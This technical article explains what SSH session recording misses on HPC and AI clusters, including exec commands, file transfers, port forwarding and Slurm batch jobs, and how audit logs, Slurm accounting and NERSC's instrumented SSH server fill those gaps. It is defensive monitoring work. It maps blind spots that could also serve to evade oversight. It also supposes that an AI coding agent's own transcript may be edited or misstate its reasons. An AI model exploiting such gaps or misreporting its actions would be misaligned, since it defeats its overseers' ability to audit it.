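# What interactive session recording misses on HPC and AI clusters: batch jobs, file transfers and port forwarding

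## What a session recording captures

Session recording stores a copy of what passes between a user's terminal and a remote shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. Organisations record sessions to audit staff and contractors, to troubleshoot, and to reconstruct security incidents. An investigator can play back a recording and watch the commands and their output appear as the user saw them.

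Session recording suits servers where people do their work by typing. On a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster, a group of linked computers that runs large calculations for many users, people type mostly to prepare work that will run later on another machine. How much of that work a recording captures depends on where the recorder runs and what data reaches it, which both follow from how a terminal works.

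### Terminals and the path of a keystroke

A terminal was once a keyboard and a printer or screen, connected by cable to a shared computer. For an interactive login, the operating system now provides a software version called a pseudo-terminal (PTY). Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of virtual devices with a two-way channel between them. In a remote login, the server program uses one end and the shell uses the other, which behaves exactly like a physical terminal. Whatever the server program writes reaches the shell as though someone had typed it, so a control-C character interrupts the running program. Whatever the shell prints comes back out at the server's end.

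Users normally reach a cluster over SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for encrypted remote login. Suppose that a user who is already logged in presses the letter "s":

1. The SSH client on the user's own machine encrypts the letter and sends it across the network.
2. The SSH server program on the remote machine, sshd, decrypts the letter and writes it to its end of the PTY.
3. The letter arrives at the shell, and the operating system or the shell sends a copy back. This copy is the echo.
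4. sshd reads the echo from the PTY, encrypts it and returns it to the client.
5. The client decrypts the echo and the letter appears on the screen.

The remote machine echoes typed letters back to the screen as output, so a recorder that stores only output still captures most typed commands. It misses passwords typed at a prompt, because programs switch the echo off there, but most sites would rather not store passwords anyway.

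### Where a recorder can sit

There are three places to put a recorder along this path. The first is around the login shell, where Red Hat Enterprise Linux uses a tool called tlog. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* explains that SSSD, the service that looks up users and handles their logins, decides whom to record, and tlog does the recording. According to Arch Linux's manual page *sssd-session-recording*, SSSD gives the system the name of tlog's recording program in place of the user's shell and puts the name of the real shell in an environment variable. The recording program then starts the real shell under a second PTY and connects that PTY to the user's terminal. According to Debian's *tlog-rec-session*, it can log everything that passes between the two, including changes in window size.

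tlog writes its recordings to the system log as structured text. A sample entry in the project's own documentation, Scribery's *Tlog*, contains the user name, the host, a session number and the audit login ID, which is the user number that Linux attaches to a process at login and passes on to its child processes. That last field is worth more than it looks, because other Linux logs carry the same number.

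An administrator has to set up recording on the machine the user connects to and name the users or groups to record, because SSSD records nobody by default. Red Hat leaves the recording of typed input off for security reasons, so recordings contain only output unless someone changes the setting. Recordings are lost at a reboot if the system log is kept only in memory, which is the default. Red Hat considers recordings of the root account unreliable for auditing because root can turn the recorder off.

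The second place to record is inside the SSH server, which already holds the decrypted bytes. Teleport, a company that makes access software for servers, records there by default and stores the entire PTY output. It says it aims to document what the user saw. A machine between the client and the server normally can't record this output, because the connection is encrypted all the way through.

The third place is a proxy that deliberately breaks this encryption. In Teleport's version, the proxy presents the client with a trusted certificate for the destination, decrypts the traffic, opens a second SSH connection to the real server and records the bytes as it passes them between the two. This lets a site record sessions on servers that run ordinary SSH software. However, an attacker with physical access to the proxy can read the decrypted traffic and the client keys in its memory, and Teleport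 rates the method as less secure than recording at the server.

How a recording reaches storage also affects how far an investigator can trust it. With synchronous recording, Teleport sends each event to a central service as it happens and ends the session if it cannot deliver one. With asynchronous recording, it writes events to the local disk and uploads them when the session ends. This lets users keep working through a network outage, but someone has more chance to alter or delete the data before the upload.

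For an interactive shell, all three positions record the same stream of text, so their replays look much alike. None of them shows what a program does internally. If a user runs a script from disk, the recording contains the script's name and whatever the script prints, which may be nothing. Teleport acknowledges this limit and offers a second kind of recording based on BPF, which observes programs from within the Linux kernel.

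### One connection, several channels

The recorders in the server and the proxy handle the whole SSH connection, which can carry more than a terminal session. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the standard for this layer of SSH, divides a single encrypted connection into channels, which are separate, numbered data streams. Either side may open a channel, and many can be active at once.

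To run something on the server, the client opens a channel of the type "session". It may ask for a PTY on that channel, but the request is optional. It then starts one program, and the standard provides three ways to do so:

- a shell request starts the user's normal shell;
- an exec request runs one named command instead of opening a shell;
- a subsystem request starts a predefined service, of which file transfer is the usual example.

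OpenSSH, the widely used SSH software from the OpenBSD project, requests a PTY by default only when the session is interactive and the client has its own terminal. This is because a terminal acts on certain characters, such as control-C, and would damage a file that contained them. Without a PTY, the session is transparent and can carry binary data reliably, according to OpenBSD's *ssh* client manual. So a recorder that copies PTY output has nothing to copy when a script runs one remote command or a program moves a file.

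Port forwarding carries other network connections inside an SSH connection, and it does not need a session. The client names a host and a port, the server connects to them, and the traffic flows through its own channel. Ylonen and Lonvick specify that these channels are independent of any session and that closing a session does not imply closing them. A recording can therefore end with the user typing "exit" while a forwarded connection under the same login stays open for hours.

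The SSH server normally logs the start, authentication and end of every connection, whether or not there was a PTY, according to OpenBSD's *sshd* manual. An assessor can compare these entries with the list of recordings to find connections that produced no recording. The entries include the account and times but show little about what the connection carried.

### The layout of a cluster

All the channels above end at the machine the user logs in to, but that machine does little of a cluster's work. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, divides a typical HPC system into four zones.

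Users connect through the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. It contains the login nodes, where people edit files and submit jobs, and often separate data transfer nodes for moving large files in and out. Conventional firewalls slow these transfers, so many sites protect the transfer nodes in other ways, and a firewall log may not cover them.

The management zone runs the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and starts them on other machines. Slurm is a common scheduler, and Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, can also be used. Ordinary users never log in to this zone; they reach the scheduler through its commands or programming interface. The zone also stores the job logs and system logs of the entire cluster.

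Calculations run in the high-performance computing zone, which may have a handful of compute nodes or tens of thousands, many with the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI training needs. The data storage zone holds the files, often petabytes of them. Running jobs read and write there directly, and users fetch the results later through the access zone.

Login nodes are the natural place for a session recorder because users have shells there. They are also the easiest place to install one, since Guo and colleagues observe that nodes in the access zone resemble ordinary business servers and that general security tools work on them. Recording is less practical on the compute nodes, where most of the computation happens, because users and administrators resent anything that reduces speed, and some traffic between nodes bypasses the kernel and its protections.

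### An example: "sbatch train.sh"

In a recorded session, a user logs in to a login node, types "sbatch train.sh", sees that Slurm has accepted batch job 48213, and logs out. The recording lasts perhaps twenty seconds.

A batch job is work that a user hands to the scheduler to run later without the user present. Here, train.sh is the job script, the file of commands that make up the job. The *sbatch* manual from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes what happens next. The sbatch command exits as soon as Slurm's controller has the script and has assigned it a job ID, which is used to find the job's records. The job may then wait in the queue. Once enough nodes are free, Slurm runs one copy of the script on the first of them and writes its output to a file, here slurm-48213.out. None of this passes through the user's terminal, which may have been closed since the day before.

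If the recording itself is sound, it establishes the following:

- somebody with valid credentials for this account logged in to this login node at a known time;
- that person submitted a file called train.sh;
- Slurm accepted the submission and gave it the number 48213;
- the terminal session ended at a known time.

A much longer list of questions stays open:

- What did train.sh contain? The recording has only its name, unless the user displayed or edited the file in the same session. Even then it has only the parts that appeared on the screen, and a script can call other files.
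- What did the job ask for? A job script can set its own options in lines that begin with "#SBATCH", so the number of nodes or GPUs need not appear on the command line. One such option turns a single submission into an array of many jobs.
- Did the job run, and if so when and on which nodes? Users can tell Slurm to hold a job until a set time or until other jobs have finished.
- Which programs did it start, which files did it read or write, and what did it connect to over the network?
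- How did it end? The user might print the output file in a later session, and a recording of that session would contain the text. But the file belongs to the user, who could have edited it in the meantime.

The most useful thing in those twenty seconds is probably the job ID. It identifies the job in Slurm's own records, which contain some of the information missing from the recording, including the job script if the site has Slurm store it. If a site keeps recordings for a year but scheduler records for only a month, most of the job IDs in its recordings will have no matching Slurm record.

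### Stolen credentials, insiders and model weights

These gaps matter more when the storage zone holds the weights of a valuable AI model. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever copies the files has in effect copied the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights, a discrete digital artifact that an organisation can keep on secured servers, with research know-how, which spreads through conversations and documents. Weights are therefore easier to guard, but one transfer can be enough to lose them. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who adapted 60 standard security controls to HPC systems for NIST, call securing these systems essential to safeguarding AI models.

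An earlier RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues dealt directly with the theft of model weights. It identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, one of which is the compromise of existing credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenBSD warns, for example, that a thief who has a user's SSH key can log in from anywhere unless the site restricts the addresses from which the key works. An insider doesn't need to steal credentials because their own account is valid.

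In both cases the login may look normal, so an investigator has to judge by what the account did afterwards. Someone copying hundreds of gigabytes would use a transfer program or a job, which puts very little text on a terminal. The evidence would be in the logs of the components that handled the data.

### Which component handles each path

The table lists the paths that a terminal recording covers poorly or not at all. What each component logs depends on how the site has configured it.

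| Path | Component that handles it | What that component can log |
|---|---|---|
| Single commands over SSH | SSH server; kernel of the machine that runs the command | The connection; the programs started, with the audit login ID |
| Scripts | Kernel of the machine that runs the script | The programs that the script starts, with the audit login ID |
| Slurm jobs | Slurm controller and accounting database; compute nodes | Job ID, user, times, nodes and exit status; activity on the nodes |
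| Kubernetes jobs | Kubernetes API server, the cluster's control interface | API audit log: who asked the interface to do what |
| File transfers | SSH server or transfer service; file system | Transfer metadata, such as user, file name, size and time |
| Port forwarding | SSH server; network monitoring equipment | The forwarding request; flow records with endpoints, times and byte counts but no content |

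## Commands and scripts run without a terminal

When a user types "ssh login1 squeue" on a laptop, SSH connects to the login node login1 and runs squeue, the Slurm command that lists the jobs in the queue. The list appears on the laptop and the connection closes, without the user ever having a shell prompt on the cluster. Scripts, file-copying programs and automation tools use SSH in the same way. A site's recording software, and sometimes one line of configuration, determines how much of this activity the site can reconstruct.

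### What an exec request does

To run squeue, the client sends the server an exec request containing the command as plain text, and normally doesn't request a PTY. Each channel can run only one program, according to Ylonen and Lonvick, so a script that runs fifty commands this way opens fifty channels.

The part of the OpenSSH server that starts programs, OpenBSD's *session.c*, handles the request in these steps:

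1. The server reads the command text from the request.
2. It checks for a forced command, which an administrator can set to run in place of whatever the client asked for.
3. If the client has no PTY, the server creates three pipes, for input, normal output and error messages. A pipe carries bytes from one program to another without changing them.
4. The server starts the user's login shell with the option "-c" and the command text. The shell runs the command and exits.
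5. The server copies bytes between the pipes and the SSH channel until the command ends.

A recorder tied to the PTY records nothing from this exchange, and even one that copies the pipes can miss the command. The command is sent in the exec request rather than typed into a pipe, and a pipe has no echo. A recorder that stores only output therefore captures the list of jobs but not the word "squeue", unless it also saves the text of the request. This matters most for commands such as cp and rm, which normally print nothing when they succeed.

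The server's own log doesn't fill this gap. At the VERBOSE level, which is more detailed than the default, OpenSSH logs a line for each program it starts, with the user name and the client's address and port. For an exec request, the line has only the word "command" in place of the command's text. According to a comment in the code, the developers leave the text out to preserve privacy.

A site can capture the command text with a forced command. OpenSSH passes the client's original command to the forced one in an environment variable, SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND, so an administrator can force a small program that logs the variable and then runs the command. The program must also handle ordinary shells and file transfers, because a forced command replaces those too. The Linux kernel's audit system can also capture the text, because the login shell receives it as an argument and the audit system can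 log the arguments of every program that starts, along with the audit login ID.

### How tlog handles single commands

tlog, the recorder in Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), also runs when there is no terminal. OpenSSH hands the text of an exec request to the login shell, and tlog's recording program normally sits in the login shell's place. It accepts the same "-c" option and passes the command on to the real shell, according to its manual page. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* gives a single remote command that deletes a file as an example of what a site can record this way.

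The recording may still not contain the command. *Client hangs if user has tlog session logging enabled* (Ossman, 2024) includes a tlog entry for a program that ran without a terminal. The entry has the user, the host, an empty terminal field and the text the program printed, but no field for the command. If tlog treats Red Hat's example the same way, the recording would contain neither the command nor any output, because a forced deletion prints nothing.

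A site can also set up tlog in a way that skips single commands. SIMP, a set of security configurations for Linux servers, starts tlog from a login hook by default, which logs only interactive shells. According to SIMP's *Session Audit*, making tlog the user's default shell logs all sessions. However, tlog still doesn't run for port forwarding or OpenSSH's built-in SFTP server, because neither starts a shell. For SFTP, the site has to rely on the server's own log.

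Many programs that use exec requests need an untouched stream of bytes, and a recorder in the middle can break them. In January 2020, a system administrator reported on tlog's mailing list that scp failed to copy a file to a server when the account's login shell was tlog, but worked again with the ordinary shell. Justin, a tlog developer, replied that scp had worked normally in tests with version 6.1, but the two did not establish the cause in that exchange.

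Two more specific bug reports from the same month both concern version 6. Volkov (2020), in *Ansible in pipeline mode fails with tlog enabled*, found that recording broke Ansible, a tool for configuring many servers at once, when Ansible sent its instructions to the remote machine through a pipe. Red Hat released a fix that November.

Caparelli (2020), in *Sessions from an rsync or scp command get corrupted*, copied a 12 MB file in both directions between a recorded machine and an unrecorded one. The upload to the recorded machine ran at 62.7 MB/s and the download from it at 3.2 MB/s. This was a single small test on two virtual machines, but the difference fits tlog's default settings, which record output (the download) but not input (the upload). The web player then couldn't open the recording of the download. Red Hat fixed the player in RHEL 8.3 and traced another fault, in which newer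 recordings disappeared from the list after a very large one, to a different component.

In March 2024, Ossman reported a problem affecting ThinLinc, a remote desktop program. Because tlog had merged the command's error messages into its normal output, the ThinLinc client waited indefinitely for text on the error stream.

Scribery's *Releases* lists the handling of piped input among the changes in version 8. Both it and ManKier's *Package tlog* give 14 as the newest version, so the 2020 reports concern much older software. An administrator should still try scp, rsync and the site's automation tools on a recorded account before turning tlog on for everyone.

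### Four other recorders

Boundary, an access proxy from HashiCorp, stores the most. It captures all the data that passes between a user and the target machine, according to HashiCorp's *Session recording*. The player shows a single command next to its output. It can't replay file transfers or port forwarding, but the raw recording contains them, and audit events include the number of bytes sent in each direction.

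The raw file is also the better source if an investigator doubts a replay. The player shows only the last value the client set for the shell variable and omits other variables, such as the search path, which can change which program a familiar command runs.

Recording all the data in a session can take a lot of storage. HashiCorp estimates that a recording takes about 20 KB for a minute of simple shell work, but 50.1 MB for a session that sends 50 MB of data. Copying 500 GB of model weights through Boundary would create a recording of about 500 GB, which the proxy would first write to its local disk. The recording store would then hold a second copy of the weights, which the site would have to protect as closely as the original.

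Tailscale, which makes private-network software, can record connections to its own SSH server, though it still described the feature as a beta in January 2026. The recordings contain output but no keystrokes. With older versions of scp, they also include the binary data of the files, though presumably only for downloads, since an upload is input. If the recorder is unreachable, Tailscale lets sessions go ahead by default, but a site can configure it to refuse or end them.

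Twingate, another access company, records at a gateway between users and servers. According to Twingate's *SSH Session Recording for Compliance*, the gateway logs a single command and its output but not the contents of files moved by scp or SFTP. For each transfer, it records the user, the time and the target server. This avoids Boundary's storage problem, but an investigator has to find the file's name and size elsewhere. The gateway records only connections that pass through it, which would normally exclude a user's onward connection from a login node to a compute node.

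Teleport's default recording captures what a terminal echoes, according to Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*. A command run without a terminal therefore leaves little or nothing to replay.

| Recorder | Single command without a terminal | File transfers | Port forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tlog as login shell | Output; probably not the command | scp and rsync downloads, as output; nothing from OpenSSH's built-in SFTP server | Nothing |
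| Boundary (HashiCorp) | Command and output | Full contents in the raw file, without replay | Full contents in the raw file, without replay |
| Tailscale | Output | File contents with older versions of scp | Not documented |
| Twingate | Command and output | User, time and server, without contents | Not documented |
| Teleport, default recording | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

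### Scripts inside a recorded shell

A script can leave just as large a gap in a terminal recording. Suppose a user types "./prepare.sh" and the script prints "done" four minutes later. The recording is the same whether the script unpacked a data set or compressed a directory and sent it to an outside server. An investigator can read the script later, but the user may have changed it by then.

Teleport offers its BPF-based recording, which it calls enhanced recording, partly for such scripts. It also helps with commands that appear on the screen in an encoded form that conceals what they do. It logs three kinds of event:

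- a command event for each program that starts, with its path, arguments, process number, parent process and return code;
- a network event for each connection, with the program, addresses and port;
- a disk event for files that programs open.

Each event also includes the user's name and the session ID. In Teleport's sample log, a user runs curl, a program that fetches web pages. The command event contains the web address the user requested, and a network event a hundredth of a second later contains the same process ID and the IP address that curl contacted. For prepare.sh, such events would show whether the script unpacked a data set or sent one away, even though the terminal output is identical. Because the events are structured data, a site can also search them and set alerts on them, which is difficult with a screen recording.

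Enhanced recording needs Linux kernel 5.8 or newer, and an administrator has to turn it on for each machine. Teleport then logs commands and network connections by default, but it logs disk events only if the site requests them in the user's role. A program can open thousands of files in a minute. Teleport's default buffer for disk events is sixteen times the size of its buffer for commands or for network connections, which gives some idea of the volume to expect. A site that worries about copied model weights will probably want disk events anyway.

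All three kinds of event together still miss some activity inside a session. A shell carries out some instructions itself, such as changing directory or writing a line of text to a file, without starting a program. A Python script that trains a model may appear as one program start and a long series of opened files, with no record of the calculation. The sample network event has no byte count, so a reader can't tell a brief query from a large upload.

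Teleport lists further limits. Users with root privileges or an unmonitored session on the same machine can interfere with the recording. The events may lack environment variables and changes to the shared libraries that a program loads. Teleport also warns that work started by background services, such as the cron scheduler, can fall outside the recorded session. The same probably applies to batch jobs, because Slurm's own service starts them on the compute nodes after the user's session has ended.

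### Commands issued by an AI coding agent

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write commands, run them and read the results, following a person's plain-language instructions. An agent on a user's laptop can work on a cluster by sending each command as an exec request. The agent's software collects the output directly, so neither end needs a terminal. An afternoon's work may consist of several hundred short commands, and a site that records only terminals would record none of them.

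An agent can also run on the login node, inside a recorded shell. The recording then contains the agent's display, which often shortens or hides long output, so the model may have acted on text that never reached the screen. The agent still starts every program through the kernel, so enhanced recording or an audit log can capture those programs as it would for a script.

Agents also log in differently from people. A person logging in to Teleport normally answers a multi-factor prompt. Teleport groups AI agents with automated build systems, which read their credentials from a file and need no separate login step, and it recommends its Machine ID service for issuing that file. If an agent uses its owner's credentials instead, the logs will record its commands under the owner's user name, and nobody can tell from that name which of them acted. Giving the agent its own identity solves this and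 takes little effort.

Agent software commonly keeps its own transcript of the user's instructions, the model's replies, the commands it issued and the output it received. The transcript can show why the agent ran a command, which system logs don't. If an agent deletes a directory, the kernel's log can record the program and the time, while the transcript may show that the user had asked for more disk space. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the transcript often contains the script's text as it was at that moment.

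The transcript is weak evidence by itself. The agent's software usually saves it where both the user and an agent with the user's permissions can edit it. The model's account of why it did something may also be wrong. An investigator should compare the commands in the transcript with program starts in a log that neither the user nor the agent can change. A command that appears in the log but not in the transcript is worth investigating.

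### NERSC's instrumented SSH server

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has recorded commands run without a terminal since at least 2009. NERSC is the main open-science computing facility of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. *Instrumented SSH*, its report from that year, describes a modified SSH server that was already running on all of its production systems. The server sent an intrusion detection system keystrokes and responses, as well as the commands and file transfers of non-interactive sessions.

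SSH's encryption protected users' passwords from eavesdroppers, but it also prevented NERSC's security staff from seeing what intruders did. In *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* (2011), Campbell describes tracing the paths that a connection can take through OpenSSH's code, then adding reporting at branches that most connections pass through and at end points with information relevant to security. The resulting log records both what a client asked for and what the server then did.

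#### Events and rules

The modified server reports each action, such as a login, a new channel or a line of typed text, as an event. Each event includes the time, the server and a number identifying the client, but does not label the action as hostile or harmless. The server sends events over an encrypted connection to a separate machine, where Bro, a network monitoring program since renamed Zeek, compares them with the site's rules. Staff could therefore write a rule for a new kind of attack without changing the SSH servers, and could test it on old logs.

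The server never waited for the analysis machine, so if that machine failed, NERSC would lose security data but users could keep working. Teleport's synchronous recording instead ends the session if recording fails.

An exec request produced an event with the text of the command, and a second event if the command ran without a PTY. Campbell covered these channels because intruders often started a remote shell without a terminal to avoid the system's usual login records, which are tied to terminals. NERSC set an alarm for this pattern and recorded the data sent in both directions.

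#### Limits on what the server stored

Recording every byte would have meant copying every file that users transferred, so the server sampled channels without a terminal. By default it applied three limits:

- it took a first sample of 1,024 bytes before judging whether the data was binary;
- after that sample, it continued only while non-printing characters made up no more than 30% of the data;
- it stored at most 0.5 MB in total from the client or from the server.

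A copied archive would thus leave about a kilobyte in the log, and a long text file would be cut off at half a megabyte. The server generated an event when it stopped recording a channel because of the 30% limit, so an investigator could at least see where the gap began. The test counted only ASCII characters as printable, so output in Greek or Chinese would presumably have failed it too.

The rule for interactive sessions was more generous. The server stored up to 15 lines or 64 KB of output after each user input, and the count restarted with the next input. Campbell reasoned that the events most relevant to security tend to come near the start of a session, and that output such as that of a long compilation has almost no value to an investigator.

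#### What NERSC found

By the time of the paper, the server had been in production for nearly three years on about 350 hosts. Those hosts had about 4,000 accounts and averaged 52,000 logins a day, or about 13 per account, which suggests that scripts made many of the logins.

Campbell reports about three dozen stolen accounts, or roughly one a month. In one case, the attacker had a password that the user had also used at another site. The attacker started a shell without a terminal, then downloaded and compiled a program meant to give them root access, but it failed. The log contained the commands and the program's output, which a terminal recorder would have missed. In another case, two intruders shared one terminal and typed messages to each other in it, so NERSC could read their discussion along with their commands. They logged in to 19 systems but never obtained root access.

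These cases are good evidence that the recordings helped staff understand intrusions. They can't show how many intrusions the server missed or how many NERSC would have caught without it. The paper had no control group, and Campbell calls the results closer to anecdote than to a test of a hypothesis.

The performance figures are more reliable, although the tests were narrow. A set of 13 remote commands took 42.78 seconds with ordinary OpenSSH and 43.03 seconds with the modified server, a slowdown of 0.6%. Copying files of around 100 MB took practically the same time with both. Campbell copied the files between directories on one machine, so the test didn't include a long-distance network. The sampling limits probably explain much of the result for binary files, because the server stopped inspecting the data almost immediately.

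*iSSH v. Auditd* (2012), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares NERSC's server with the Linux audit system. NERSC's server was better for keystrokes and alerts, but it couldn't show whether somebody had edited, moved or copied files within the system. The audit system logged far more kinds of activity, but it produced very large logs and many false alarms. A site with enough storage has good reason to run both.

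#### NERSC today

NERSC tells users in an undated notice on its website that it runs a modified SSH server on all its systems. It says it records most of their keystrokes and anything its systems display on their screens, and analyses the data with Zeek. NERSC must have written or revised the notice after Campbell's paper, which still used Zeek's old name, Bro. NERSC also records sessions that users open from its systems to other institutions. It tries to filter out passwords but warns that the filtering is not completely reliable. The notice describes interactive sessions and gives no limits for channels without a terminal, so it doesn't confirm that the figures from 2011 still apply.

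NERSC also collects far more operational data than it did then. *Operating End-to-End HPC Data Center Observability at Scale* (Romanus and Lalli, 2026) describes Omni, a platform that takes in millions of metrics and log entries per second, from processor readings to the temperature of cooling water. The abstract doesn't mention SSH data, and the notice describes a separate, heavily protected store for it.

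Like NERSC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois (NCSA) monitors SSH use. Its undated policy extends monitoring to all user interactions with its systems. In the policy, NCSA attributes 25% of security incidents in its HPC environments to compromised user credentials.

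## Slurm batch jobs

A recording of "sbatch train.sh" ends with a job ID. Slurm holds most of the remaining evidence, but how much depends on the site. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, Slurm keeps no accounting records until an administrator chooses where to store them. It also doesn't store the text of job scripts by default, which is a separate option.

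### From the sbatch command to the running script

Slurm's controller, slurmctld, runs on a server in the management zone. Each compute node runs a service called slurmd, which starts a helper program, slurmstepd, for each part of a job. Another service, slurmdbd, writes accounting records to a database. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes how these programs work together. For train.sh, the sequence is roughly as follows:

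1. The sbatch command reads the script, combines its options with those from the command line and the user's environment variables, and sends a request to the controller. A credential in the request contains the user's numeric ID.
2. The controller passes the request to any job_submit plugins, which are add-ons that can log, change or reject it.
3. The controller checks that the user may have what the request asks for, assigns a job ID and places the job in the queue. It keeps its own copy of the script.
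4. When enough nodes are free, slurmstepd on the first node switches to the user's ID and runs the script.
5. If the script calls srun to start a program on several nodes, srun asks the controller for a job step, which is a part of a job with its own record. The controller returns a signed credential, and srun uses it to start the program through slurmd on those nodes.
6. When the job ends, the controller logs that fact, and the accounting record gets an end time and an exit code.

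A terminal recording covers only the user's side of step 1. A plugin can log the request at step 2, the database can store the script and the job's details, and each compute node's kernel can log the programs that start in steps 4 and 5. The controller isn't directly involved in starting programs on the nodes, because SchedMD wants to keep the controller's workload low. Its log therefore can't show what a job did once it was running.

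The accounting database contains one record for the whole job and one for each step. The script runs in a "batch" step, and each srun command inside it creates a numbered step, such as 48213.0. Slurm also stores the command line that created each job or step, called the submit line. If train.sh contains the line "srun python train.py", the database will contain that command even at a site that doesn't store scripts. If the line is just "python train.py", the program runs inside the batch step and the database doesn't record its command line. A site can capture more of these commands by asking users to start their main programs with srun.

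Slurm tracks processors, memory and nodes by default but not GPUs, so an AI cluster has to add GPUs to the list of tracked resources. Job IDs also restart once they reach a maximum. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that reads accounting records, explains that a search for a job ID returns only the most recent match unless the investigator asks for duplicates. The investigator can use the submission time to distinguish the job in an old recording from a later job with the same ID.

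### Four ways to submit a job

Users can also start jobs with srun, salloc or a web interface, and these methods leave very different amounts of text in a recording.

When a user types srun at a login prompt, Slurm finds the nodes, runs one program on them and normally sends the output back to the user's terminal. The salloc command reserves nodes and opens a shell, as SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* explains. That shell runs on the login node or, if the site is configured that way, on a compute node. Either way, the text passes through the terminal where the user typed salloc, so a recorder on the login node captures it.

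Slurm's REST interface, slurmrestd, accepts job requests from other programs over HTTP, so a user can submit a job from a script on a laptop or from a web portal without a shell on the cluster.

| Route | What a terminal recording contains | Job script available to store |
|---|---|---|
| sbatch | The command and the job ID | Yes |
| srun at a login prompt | The command and usually the program's output | No |
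| salloc | The command and the text of the shell that follows | No |
| REST interface | Nothing | Yes, for batch jobs |

Session recording and script storage therefore complement each other fairly well. Recording captures the terminal text from interactive routes, which have no script to store, while script storage keeps the scripts of batch jobs, which send little text to a terminal.

Even sbatch often runs without a terminal, because other software can submit jobs, and so can a job already running on a compute node. For example, NVFlare is a system for training models across several organisations without pooling their data. According to its *Slurm Job Launcher*, a long-running parent process submits, monitors and cancels a separate Slurm job for each training task. A recording might show someone starting the parent process once, while the scheduler's records might show hundreds of jobs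 over the following month.

After submitting a job, a user can connect a terminal to its input and output with sattach while it runs, or change some of its settings, such as its start time, with scontrol. Any recordings of the user's later sessions are therefore also worth searching for the job ID.

### Storing the job script

The controller keeps its copy of a script only while the job is in its memory. Edmon (2019), in *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, asked SchedMD for a more permanent copy. The Harvard cluster that Edmon helps run handled so many jobs that the controller discarded each one 15 minutes after it ended. Users asked about failed jobs days later and often didn't remember what they had submitted.

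SchedMD added script storage in version 21.08. An administrator turns it on with a setting called AccountingStoreFlags, which accepts these two values among others:

- job_script stores the full text of the script for each batch job;
- job_env stores the environment variables that the user's shell had at submission, such as the search path.

An investigator can retrieve the example job's script with "sacct -j 48213 --batch-script" and its environment with "sacct -j 48213 --env-vars". Both commands require a job ID, because requesting every script at once could overload the system. Only the job's owner and Slurm's operators and administrators can retrieve the script and environment.

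Once a site keeps accounting records, Slurm saves the submit line without a separate setting, and this line supplies details missing from the script. *cli_filter*, a NERSC presentation (Jacobsen, 2017), gives the example of a user who types "sbatch -N 5 --reservation=dmj test.sh input.dat". The script contains the time limit and the type of node, but the number of nodes, the reservation and the name of the input file appear only on the command line. The number of threads per process may appear in neither place, because users often set it in an environment variable.

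Submit lines and environments can also contain secrets, because users put passwords and access tokens in both. According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, Slurm lets all users see each other's job records by default, presumably including submit lines. A site can restrict this access with the PrivateData setting. In version 26.05, sbatch began removing one of Slurm's own login tokens from the environment at submission, according to SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1*. SchedMD did this so that srun would work inside batch scripts, but it should also keep that token, though not keys for other services, out of the database.

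#### The size limit

Slurm accepts scripts of up to 4 MB by default, according to the manual text that Johanson (2017) posted in *Limit size submission script*. A SchedMD developer gives the figure as 4 GB in the discussion of Edmon's request, which looks like a slip. An administrator can change the limit, but it must stay below the database's maximum message size.

Some users submit scripts larger than 4 MB, which is very large for a script. Hadjieleftheriou (2015), in *sbatch submission failures for very large bash scripts*, reported that Slurm rejected a 7 MB script. SchedMD recommended keeping the job script short and moving the rest into a separate file. This is sensible advice for running a cluster, but Slurm doesn't store the separate file.

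#### Gaps when the database is down

If slurmdbd stops responding, the controller queues accounting records and delivers them later. If the queue fills up, the controller starts dropping records, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. An assessor who finds job IDs missing from the database should therefore check for an outage before suspecting deletion. A site can avoid the problem by setting an alert on the queue's length.

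### Database growth and purging

Suppose a busy cluster runs 50,000 jobs a day and the average script is 4 KB. Storing every script would take 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. If only one script in ten were new, storing each distinct script once would take 7.3 GB a year.

Salk (2022), in *Size limit when using AccountingStoreFlags=job_script*, did the same calculation for Ulm University. Storing scripts for 10,000 jobs a day, also at 4 KB per script, would add about 14 GB a year. Ulm's database had reached 100 GB after 5.4 million jobs without any scripts, and nearly all of that was in the job step table. That is about 20 KB per job, so storing scripts would have made the database grow about a fifth faster. SchedMD's support staff confirmed that the estimate was mostly right for version 21.08, but warned that job arrays would take more space because that version stored a separate copy of the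 script for every job in an array.

Slurm 22.05 stores each distinct script once. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and looks for it among the scripts already in the database. If it finds a match, the new job's record points to the existing copy. This saves space when users submit the same file repeatedly, but saves little when a tool writes a new date or output directory into the script for every run, because changing a single character changes the hash. Teams that test hundreds of training settings often use such tools, so an AI cluster may save less space than a university cluster.

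Edmon (2023) recalls in *enabling job script archival* that, before this change, Harvard's database grew so large that it prevented a Slurm upgrade, and administrators had to delete the stored scripts and environments. After the change, scripts took up a reasonable amount of space, but environments kept growing because some variables differed with the user's location. Harvard had never really used the environments for debugging and dropped them again. Edmon advises other sites to store only scripts.

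That is good advice for user support, but a security investigator has more use for the environment. Two jobs with identical scripts can run different code if search-path variables such as PATH and PYTHONPATH differ. A site that can't store whole environments could use a job_submit plugin to log just a few of these variables.

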